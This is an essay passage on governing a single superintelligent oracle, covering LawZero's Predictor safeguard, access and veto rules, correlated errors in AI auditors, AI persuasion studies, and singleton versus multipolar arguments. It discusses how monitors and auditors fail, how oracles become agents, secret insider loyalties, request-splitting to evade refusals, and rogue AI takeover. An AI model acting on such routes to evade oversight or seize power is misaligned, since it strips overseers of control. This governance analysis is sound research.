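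The Predictor then learns to estimate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given this fixed set of data. A second component, the Explainer, generates unseen facts that might explain the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. People can then inspect these possible explanations as well as the probabilities.

Nothing that happens because of the Predictor's answers may affect its training. The designers cannot reward it for good results, or even choose between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true. LawZero compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to be proved right. Training that never rewarded the Predictor for the match's result would not encourage this behavior. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asked.

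Bengio and colleagues use that ability as a safeguard. Before releasing an answer, an ordinary program around the Predictor has it estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. The program withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far. If the chance of a bank run is 0.10 without a forecast, the odds are 1 to 9. Publishing the alarming forecast would raise them to 19 to 1, or 171 times as high, so the program would withhold it. Publishing a forecast of 0.05 would lower the odds.

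When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, the program chooses between them using written rules that auditors can inspect. If someone has already listed bank runs among the harms to avoid, it could publish 0.05, which is accurate and harmless. A counterfactual oracle would have to report 0.10.

### What the safety proof covers

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor. They sort all possible Predictors into groups whose members have about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

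The argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checking a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users to cause widespread harm. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful, since one mistaken belief about psychology could cause thousands of errors. Nobody can directly calculate C or R for a realistic system. Experiments could show that R is too large but could not by themselves show that it is small enough.

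They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful results. In a toy example that shows the strength and limits of this idea, a counter moves left or right, and published forecasts influence each step. A Predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't steer the counter to 7, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −7. It could still hold the counter at zero, which is its own mirror image.

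The proof does not cover several dangers that would matter to a global body, including honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and harm from a single small error. One bad forecast, for example, might start a bank run. Even a perfect Predictor could miss a danger if the data contained no sign of it. A network might also contain knowledge that it can't put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would still need independent checks and controls on what it could do.

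Much of the engineering also remains to be done. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting program must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero began with $40 million from donors, while a single leading training run may soon cost billions. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* adds that LawZero will have to show that its system works and persuade the large AI companies to use it.

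### From adviser to agent

Turning a good oracle into an agent would take little work. A short program could query the oracle for which of several actions would most increase the chance of some goal, carry out that action, report the result to the oracle and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They would put any agency in code that people can inspect and have the Predictor block dangerous actions, but they leave the safety of such systems to future work. According to Be Giant, LawZero's first product will work alongside agents, monitoring systems such as Claude and Gemini and stopping actions that look too risky.

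People would have strong reasons to let the oracle act directly. Having officials approve each step would be slow, and if the oracle's advice was nearly always good, their approval would become a formality. A bank regulator with an hour to prevent a collapse might want the oracle to move the money itself. Even without a direct connection, people might run a long program or build a machine that the oracle had designed and nobody fully understood. The oracle would then, in practice, be acting through them. The global body could accept only answers that experts could check, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having a superintelligence.

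A monopoly would ease some of this pressure. In an open race, a company that kept its system as an oracle could lose customers to one that sold agents, and a cautious army could lose to a faster one. The operators of the world's only superintelligence could wait for people to read its answers. They would lose that freedom if they discovered a secret rival that was already using agents.

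## Governing one oracle for everyone

Suppose engineers build the world's only superintelligence as an oracle that answers honestly and has no aims of its own. The global body must still decide whose questions it will answer, because an honest answer about how to shut down a country's power grid is more dangerous than a wrong one.

Proposals for international control often stop at the principle of fair access, which is harder to endorse when two members want opposite things. In late 2023, the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, asked specialists in 65 countries to rate several governance models. One would put the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres and give every party to a treaty "symmetric access rights". *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 42% thought this would be highly effective,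 and 47% said the same of a model led by a UN agency.

### One question, from request to use

Suppose country A wants to ask the oracle how to defeat country B's missile defence. A may only want to restore the balance, because if B can stop every missile, it can attack without fearing retaliation. Or A may be planning its own attack. The same answer would serve both purposes, and an official reading the request can't tell which one A has in mind.

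The global body first needs a rule about who may question the oracle. If only governments may, a dictator can keep his country's access to himself. If universities and companies may too, a government can pass its question to a friendly laboratory, so the body has to find out who is behind each request.

Somebody must then put the requests in order, because even an enormous data centre can work on only a limited number of hard problems at once. An official with no power to refuse A's question could still delay it by putting 10,000 questions about medicine ahead of it until B has finished its next upgrade. Selling places in the queue would favour rich countries. A lottery would be harder to manipulate, but an urgent question about an epidemic might have to wait behind a trivial one.

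A could get around a refusal by breaking its request into pieces, asking how a certain radar distinguishes a warhead from a balloon, how sharply an interceptor can turn and how cheaply a factory could make decoys. Each piece might pass as ordinary engineering. To see the pattern, the body would need a record of everything each country had asked, and anyone who stole it would learn what every government feared and planned. Officials would also have to refuse before the oracle answered. If they read the answers first and withheld only the ones that would work, A could infer from each refusal that a method existed.

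If only A sees the answer, B is in danger without knowing it. If B sees it too, B will fix the weakness, so A has little reason to ask. The staff who handle the answer may also understand it well enough to sell it.

The answer is hard for anyone to check. A's engineers could test parts of it in simulations, but only a war would test all of it. The body's members would know even less about B's defences.

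Finally, A has to build something, since the oracle takes no action itself. The body could supply the answer on condition that A only studies it, and send inspectors to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with nuclear material. The agency has said that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but its inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors can't weigh an answer as they can uranium, and A can't give it back, so the body would have to exercise most of its control before the oracle replied.

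### The same question under four rules

With open access, A gets its answer. B can then ask how to repair the weakness, A can ask how to defeat the repair, and so on indefinitely. Both sides get equally good advice, so the side that can build faster has the advantage. Armed groups with no territory to retaliate against could also ask.

Equal national quotas would not stop A either, because a quota limits how many questions a country asks, not what they are about. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members may ask 100 questions a year. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as many as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Small countries might sell theirs, and a bloc of 30 allies could pool 3,000. Quotas based on population would avoid this but would give India and China together more than a third of all questions.

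If A needed majority approval, it would have to win 97 of the 193 votes. It would also have to describe what it wanted to know, which would warn B. The result would probably depend more on alliances than on danger. If A had more allies, an organisation that B belonged to would have helped to disarm B. If B were strong enough to build its own superintelligence, it would then have good reason to leave.

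The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that majority voting can work among rivals. Its 35-member board has no vetoes, and on 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so a veto for the great powers would have prevented the finding. But the board's main recourse against a serious breach is to report it to the Security Council, where both countries have vetoes. Strong states may tolerate majority voting at the agency because its votes have little effect on them, whereas an oracle's answers could affect them far more.

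If each major power has a veto, B can block the question if it is a major power, but needs an ally with a veto if it is a small country. This rule works fairly well for questions about weapons, at least between major powers, but it would be disastrous for questions about cheating. If inspectors wanted to ask where a secret data centre is likely to be, and the evidence pointed to a major power, that power would veto the question.

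A treaty could set different rules for questions on different subjects. Anyone might be allowed to ask medical questions, while a question about defeating a country's defences might need that country's consent, whatever its size. Inspectors could ask about violations of the treaty without anyone's permission. Much would depend on how officials sorted the questions, because a question about how a virus spreads could belong to medicine or to weapons research. The major powers might also refuse to join a body whose inspectors could investigate them freely.

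### The price of a veto

The founders of the United Nations faced the same choice. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how any member of the League of Nations' Council could block action, which led to gridlock, and how the League also faltered without the United States. In 1945 the great powers therefore gave only five countries a veto, partly to keep them committed to the new organisation. When smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally warned that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

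The five powers joined and stayed, but the veto has often prevented the Council from acting. By the end of 2025 they had cast 320 vetoes, 155 of them Soviet or Russian and 94 American. They cast 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. These figures leave out proposals that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain.

One modest reform relies on embarrassing countries that use their Security Council veto. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet "within 10 working days" of a veto to discuss it, under a resolution quoted in Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a proposal about monitoring sanctions on Iran, and the Assembly met as required on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

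There is little sign that these meetings deter vetoes. *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting* reports 17 vetoes in the rule's first two and a half years, almost three times as many as in a comparable earlier period. As a Russian diplomat, Evstigneeva had an interest in belittling a rule that often embarrasses her country, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have increased the number anyway. Still, a global body should not expect publicity alone to restrain a major power that wants to block a question.

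Another option is to block a question only when at least two major powers object, so that no country could protect itself alone. But this wouldn't restrain powers that vote together, as China and Russia often do. China cast all 15 of its vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025 alongside Russia. The rule would also give every other major power a reason to find a partner.

### Secret questions

All these rules assume that every question goes through the proper channel, but the people who run the oracle could secretly question it and delete the record. An operator who learned how to defeat every country's defences would have decisive power, even if the oracle had treated every official request fairly.

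*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes similar dangers in AI companies that use their best systems internally. A coup has usually needed many human conspirators, but a small group with very advanced AI might stage one without them. Power could also shift unintentionally if governments came to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic work. A global body would present both dangers on a larger scale.

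A member state could gain secret access to the oracle through its staff. American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. The inspectors were supposed to work for the UN, but they depended on equipment and experts lent by governments. Running an oracle would require even rarer skills, and many of the people who have them would come from a few American and Chinese companies.

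States can also capture a body by blocking appointments to it. In September 2025 the Security Council authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran. António Guterres proposed members, but they were never approved, so the panel had no members. The Associated Press reported that an American diplomat told the Council that others had delayed or refused appointments to similar panels for Yemen and the Central African Republic. If each major power could reject the oracle's auditors, the body's audit office might have no staff.

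The host country could interfere more directly, by cutting off the data centre's electricity or sending in soldiers. When the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the General Assembly in New York in 1988, the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. A data centre that draws as much power as a large city could not move to another city in a few weeks, as diplomats can.

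Keeping copies of the oracle in several countries would limit what any one host could do. It would also help reveal tampering, because identical copies with the same settings should give the same answer to the same question. But each copy is another place where someone could ask questions in secret. If each of five custodians had a 2% chance of misusing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

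The body could instead require three of the five custodians to approve each question with their own keys, much as Forethought would divide the key to its project's model. If each custodian's misconduct were independent of the others', the yearly chance of three corrupt custodians would be about 1 in 13,000. But three allies could easily act together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes this point about military coups, which governments try to prevent by dividing force among rival units. Dividing control of computers helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. The custodians would therefore have to be countries that were unlikely to conspire, such as the United States, China and India, but such countries would also find it hardest to agree on which questions to approve.

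### Changing the rules and letting powers expire

Nobody could write perfect rules before seeing what a superintelligence can do, so members must be able to amend them. If the rules are too easy to amend, a bloc could legally take over the body. In the UN General Assembly, countries with less than a tenth of the world's people can cast two-thirds of the votes.

The UN Charter makes it almost impossible to seize control of the organization, but also almost impossible to reform it. As Security Council Report explains, an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can protect its own veto. An amendment to the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute needs acceptance by only two-thirds of the members. It then binds everyone, though a member that objects may leave. Even so, an amendment to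 enlarge the agency's board, which members approved in 1999, had not come into force 25 years later. A right to leave would also be much more dangerous in a treaty that protected a monopoly on superintelligence.

An oracle's charter could require two votes, several years apart, for any change to voting rights or secrecy. This would prevent a temporary majority from rewriting those rules in a crisis but still let a lasting majority change them eventually. Technical rules, such as how many questions the queue can hold, would need only one vote.

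An expiry date keeps a power from becoming permanent by neglect, because the power lapses unless members renew it. But the effect depends heavily on what expires, as the dispute over Iran shows. The 2015 nuclear deal had lifted UN sanctions, but under its "snapback" procedure they would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China opposed their return in 2025 but couldn't prevent it, because they needed to pass a resolution and a veto can only block one. A year later, the mandate of the panel monitoring the sanctions came up for renewal. Russia and China vetoed it, so the sanctions remain in force without the panel's experts. A Russian veto had ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in 2024.

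If the auditors' mandate expired and the operators' did not, a major power could veto the auditors' renewal and leave the oracle running without oversight. It would be safer to keep auditors in place until members voted to remove them, and to let permission to answer certain questions, such as those about weapons, expire every year unless members renewed it.

Putting an expiry date on the oracle as a whole would be harder. After ten years, hospitals and electricity networks might depend on its advice, and members would renew the oracle's mandate however badly the body had behaved. A state with a veto could also demand concessions in return for agreeing to renewal. The expiry date would be a real limit only if members kept enough human expertise and ordinary AI to manage for a while without the oracle.

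### Five advisers or one

A government today can put the same question to several advisers. Suppose it has five, each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

A single oracle must therefore be right 94% of the time to match five advisers who are individually much worse.

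A superintelligent oracle might easily be right more often than separate advisers, but every country that relied on it would share its mistakes. If 100 countries each had a separate adviser who was right 80% of the time, about 20 would get a given question wrong, and the other 80 might warn them. If they all relied on an oracle that was right 94% of the time, all 100 would get the same 6% of questions wrong.

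The oracle compares better with the five advisers if they are AI models, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. The majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, apart from some questions being harder than others, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

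Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. The models were also wrong on about 9% of the questions where all nine agreed.

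The questions came from a collection chosen to include many on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But other tests have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

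Forecasts show the same overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions that had already been resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation arises because any sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to people on a forecasting website, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

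If five advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Similar AIs tend to make the same errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that three models giving stock-market tips were worth only 1.03 independent voters. Applying the paper's simple model of correlated voting to the five advisers, with a correlation of 0.4, gives a majority that is right about 83% of the time, so the oracle would have to be more accurate than that to outperform them. If the alternative is several similar AIs rather than a varied group of people, the world would lose less by relying on one system than the usual argument for independent advice suggests.

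### Checking answers that nobody understands

The same evidence weakens the case for one of the most popular safeguards, having rival AIs audit the oracle. An auditor trained on similar data by similar methods may approve the oracle's mistakes because it would have made the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so a more accurate auditor might be less independent of the oracle.

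They also found that a model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. It could not recognise a right answer to a question it had got wrong. An auditor much less capable than the oracle would have this problem constantly. The monopoly would also make capable auditors scarce, because nobody outside the project could lawfully build one. The body would have to pay for a second team inside the project, with its own training data and methods, and protect it from the managers whose system it was criticising.

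Human reviewers make more varied mistakes than the models do. By Kohli's measure, the human readers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. People can also test an answer by running the drug trial or building the bridge at a small scale, which checks the result without anyone having to follow the reasoning. Testing takes time, and it is of little use for A's question about missile defence or for advice about an economy, where there is only one economy to try it on.

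Members who couldn't understand or test an answer would be tempted to ask the oracle to explain it, and they would then be judging how convincing the explanation was rather than whether the answer was correct.

### The power to persuade

Today's AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics, prepare in advance and win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters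 did. After eight hours of coaching based on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly because it said more. It wrote much longer messages with almost no delay and made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false.

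An honest oracle would not deliberately make false claims, but it could still win an argument by producing more points than a committee had time to examine. The body could therefore limit the oracle to short answers with probabilities and forbid it from advising on the body's own votes, though these limits would make complicated answers harder to explain. The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, among the people the researchers could contact again. Officials who consulted an oracle every day would not have months between consultations for the effect to fade.

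Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that equal access doesn't remove the supplier's influence, because the supplier can decide which positions its system will argue for. Equal quotas for every country would not help if the operator could quietly adjust the answers.

A second study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), suggests that quiet adjustment is harder than it sounds. The researchers built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly set one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

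Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first was too small to distinguish from no effect. The secretly altered chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. Even users who did see one moved much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users of the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

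This is reassuring about people who would ask an oracle for recipes and travel plans, but less so about governments, which would raise the contested subjects themselves and read the replies closely. The study also relied on a gentle instruction to an existing model, and Velez and colleagues note that training a model to persuade could have a stronger effect. Companies have a commercial reason not to manipulate users, who can move to a competitor if they become suspicious, but the world's only oracle would have no competitor for them to move to.

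Citizen panels could take some decisions away from both the oracle and its operators. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from experts on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a more liberal law. Voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 2018. A panel drawn from many countries could settle which kinds of question the oracle should refuse, because that is mainly a judgement about values. Such a panel would be a poor way to decide A's request, because its members would have to learn military secrets and keep them. They would also need to hear from people who disagreed with one another, because a panel briefed by the oracle might only repeat the oracle's view.

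Publishing the questions and answers would help most against a hidden slant. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same question repeatedly and watching for changes. With a public archive, a researcher could check whether Norwegians and Nigerians got the same advice about taxes, or whether answers about a member state became more favorable after it increased its contribution. The archive would also let every country use answers requested by any one of them, which would make quotas matter less.

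Publishing the answer to A's question would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. The body could release such answers after a delay, but missile defences stay in service for decades. Until then, the public would have to rely on a few auditors with access to the sealed files, and the major powers would want to choose those auditors.

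## One system compared with many

Auditors, citizen panels and public archives can restrain an oracle's operators only if somebody outside the project can act on what these reveal. Supporters of several systems rely on outsiders having that power, because they expect good systems to stop a bad one. Those who favor a single system think the first bad one could do irreparable damage before anybody stopped it, so they want the world to build as few systems as possible, and to build them slowly.

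### The case for one

Unlike the teams in race models, a single project has no competitor to overtake it, so it can delay a dangerous step for months and need not give up safety for speed. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, add that it could gather the best researchers in one place, where they would work on both building the system and making it safe. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later bomb programmes were more careless, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops. But the Manhattan Project was itself a race to build a bomb before Germany, which never built one.

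One project might also be easier to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading projects in the United States and allied countries. The merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and government experts would help protect it. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it had enough staff and buildings, it could offer thieves more ways in than several smaller projects would. Forethought thinks a merger would probably keep the technology from weaker thieves, but is less sure that a merger would keep it from China.

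A more ambitious argument starts from the possibility that somebody will end up ruling the world anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) supposes that engineers can align AGI and that a large intelligence explosion follows. Whoever runs the first project decides what its systems will obey, and by default its board has the final say. The project might soon automate almost the whole economy, build a robot army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. It would then effectively be a world government. It could hand power back, but nobody could force it to. On this argument, other countries should therefore get their share of control before the system exists.

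Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government could seize it first. A government acting alone would face fewer obstacles, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop, so its rules would matter most.

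Forethought favours giving each member a fixed number of votes, weighted by country. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. But fixed votes could become badly disproportionate as real populations changed.

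Forethought would restrict membership to democracies. One reason is that replacing one ruler with 100 million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Several billion people would be excluded, and they might object to a calculation that makes their exclusion look minor. A second reason is that global democracy might not be very democratic. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

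Forethought holds these conclusions weakly, and says only that the possibility of a world government makes such arrangements more desirable. The first project would not rule anyone if progress were gradual and competitors soon caught up. If progress were sudden, the members would have to keep their agreement just when they had the most to gain from breaking it.

### When nobody outside can correct it

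Bostrom described the main weakness of a singleton in 2005: "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A country that ruins its economy today may lose ground to its neighbours. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to better-run societies. Sometimes other states invade. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last for ever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself. That would reduce the danger of stagnation, but a singleton that later turned bad could abolish those societies.

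This could happen even if the system is aligned. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The system can defeat the army if the president orders it to capture the data centres, and DARPA can refuse if Congress demands that it give up control. Better alignment makes such a coup easier, because the system reliably does what its controller wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

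Forethought's 2024 note explains why a single project would make a coup more likely. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers, so other people get access to nearly the same capabilities. A monopoly could keep its best system for itself. Insiders might also give the system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but took one person's side in a crisis. If several projects existed, more outside experts would have the skill and motive to expose this. A president also has limited time for AI developers. A single project would get most of it, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

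Something like privileged access has already occurred on a small scale. According to Nonzero's *Trump's Time Release AI Power Grab*, the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable model off the market, saying it could help cyberattackers. The administration still had access to Mythos, essentially the same model with fewer safeguards, which had never been sold to the general public. This advantage was limited because people could still buy comparable models from other companies, which they couldn't do under a monopoly.

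Political theorists have long proposed dividing power to prevent its abuse. In "Bounding Power", Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply this republican tradition to superintelligence. Such a system, in a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Andy Hall's *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, who thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could block one another. In the version that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) republished, Hall distinguishes a company that becomes too powerful for any state to regulate from a state that uses AI to make opposition impossible. A country guards against both dangers only while its government and AI companies remain separate. In *Locked Down*, Leicht would also divide control within the state,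 between intelligence and civilian agencies and between the executive and the legislature, and give outside bodies a share.

A singleton could have several branches too, but they would be weaker than Rome's. Each Roman body controlled something the others needed, such as money or troops. Three councils that gave orders to the same superintelligence would have no power of their own, and whichever one it obeyed would prevail over the others. Forethought similarly argues that the managers of a single project could abandon checks and balances that were only a matter of policy, whereas a company with rivals has to keep its customers to survive.

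Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. But Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a slower, safer project.

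This conclusion also applies more directly to an American monopoly than to a global one. Several governments with real control could resist a president who tried to take over, and a project that included China would not provoke China to race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state loses nothing domestically by concentrating power. That is a reason for a democracy to keep its own AI industry plural while it competes, but a weaker one if the two countries agree to stop competing.

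### Systems that watch one another

Turchin and Denkenberger compare a "net of AIs" to an immune system. A human body has about 30 trillion cells and several layers of defence against any cell that starts to multiply without limit. Similarly, many AIs could watch one another and jointly suppress any that tried to take over. They would also have different goals, so a mistake in one system's goals would not decide everyone's future. If they coordinated well enough, the net would count as a singleton despite having many members.

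A net of AIs can work only if the AIs gain from cooperating, they can settle disputes peacefully, and some of them have goals that are good for people. The net could fail, just as immune systems sometimes fail to stop cancer. Turchin and Denkenberger do not know whether it would be stable, break down into war or end with one AI as dictator.

The net's advantage depends on noticing trouble early. Suppose ten equally capable AIs belong to it and one breaks away, so that the others outmatch it by nine to one. If the rogue doubles its capability every month while the others stand still, it will be 8 times as capable as any one of them after three months and 16 times after four, so the net must act within about three months or lose. Turchin and Denkenberger propose that all the teams share their results, so that nobody can get far ahead and a team that falls silent attracts attention. When German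 physicists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, their silence served as a similar warning. But sharing would also help outsiders who used the results and shared nothing in return.

Yoshua Bengio has argued for several coordinated public laboratories instead of one. If a government captured one laboratory, or a laboratory's system went wrong, the others could respond. This arrangement keeps some of the caution of a single project because the laboratories would not compete for customers. It also provides some of the outside correction that Bostrom thought a singleton would lack.

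Eric Drexler's 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence" proposes an alternative without rival agents. Many AI services would each do a limited job. One might design a chip, another might test it and a third might look for flaws in the test. Together they could do most of what people want from a superintelligence, and a service with no long-term goals would have little reason to conspire with the others. As with an oracle, though, somebody could connect the services to form an agent. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss a related possibility, an "intelligent medium" that improves through the interaction of its parts, as markets and science do. They warn that it could destroy things people value without anyone choosing to, and that a single fast-improving agent might emerge from it.

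Even misaligned systems might treat people better if there were several of them. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* models a superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth. If people can flee to a rival's territory, each system has to leave them enough to make them stay. In the model, a single system has no rivals, but it collects from everyone, so even a misaligned one has an "encompassing interest" in keeping people alive and productive. Both incentives depend on people producing something the system wants. A superintelligence with cheaper and better robots might value people's land more than their work.

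One argument against many systems is that developers may race to build them, and the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate when development is decentralised. Competition could also continue once the systems exist. Rendall and colleagues point out that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, and that those who do not put power first may lose influence to those who do. The systems could also collude, or merge and exclude people. One reader of *How to make the future better* fears a slower failure, in which constant competition derails progress in philosophy and the world misses opportunities that only better ideas would reveal.

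Some designs combine elements of both arrangements. Forethought suggests that one closely supervised project could do the initial large-scale training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, the leading company could be required to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. This would limit its lead and so reduce the risk that it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

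### One bad system or one good one

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether good systems can restrain bad ones. Suppose five independent projects each have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence. If one bad system is enough for disaster, all five must succeed, and the risk is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If one good system is enough for safety, disaster requires all five to fail, and the risk is

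0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

Now suppose that a single project, with nobody to race against, takes longer and halves its risk to 5%. Its risk would be about an eighth of the five projects' combined risk under the first assumption, but 5,000 times their combined risk under the second.

The truth may lie somewhere in between, with disaster occurring only if there are enough bad systems to overpower the good ones.

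| Bad systems needed for disaster | Risk with five independent projects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% |

At 5%, the single project is safer if two bad systems could defeat three good ones. If it would take three bad systems to defeat two good ones, the five projects are safer.

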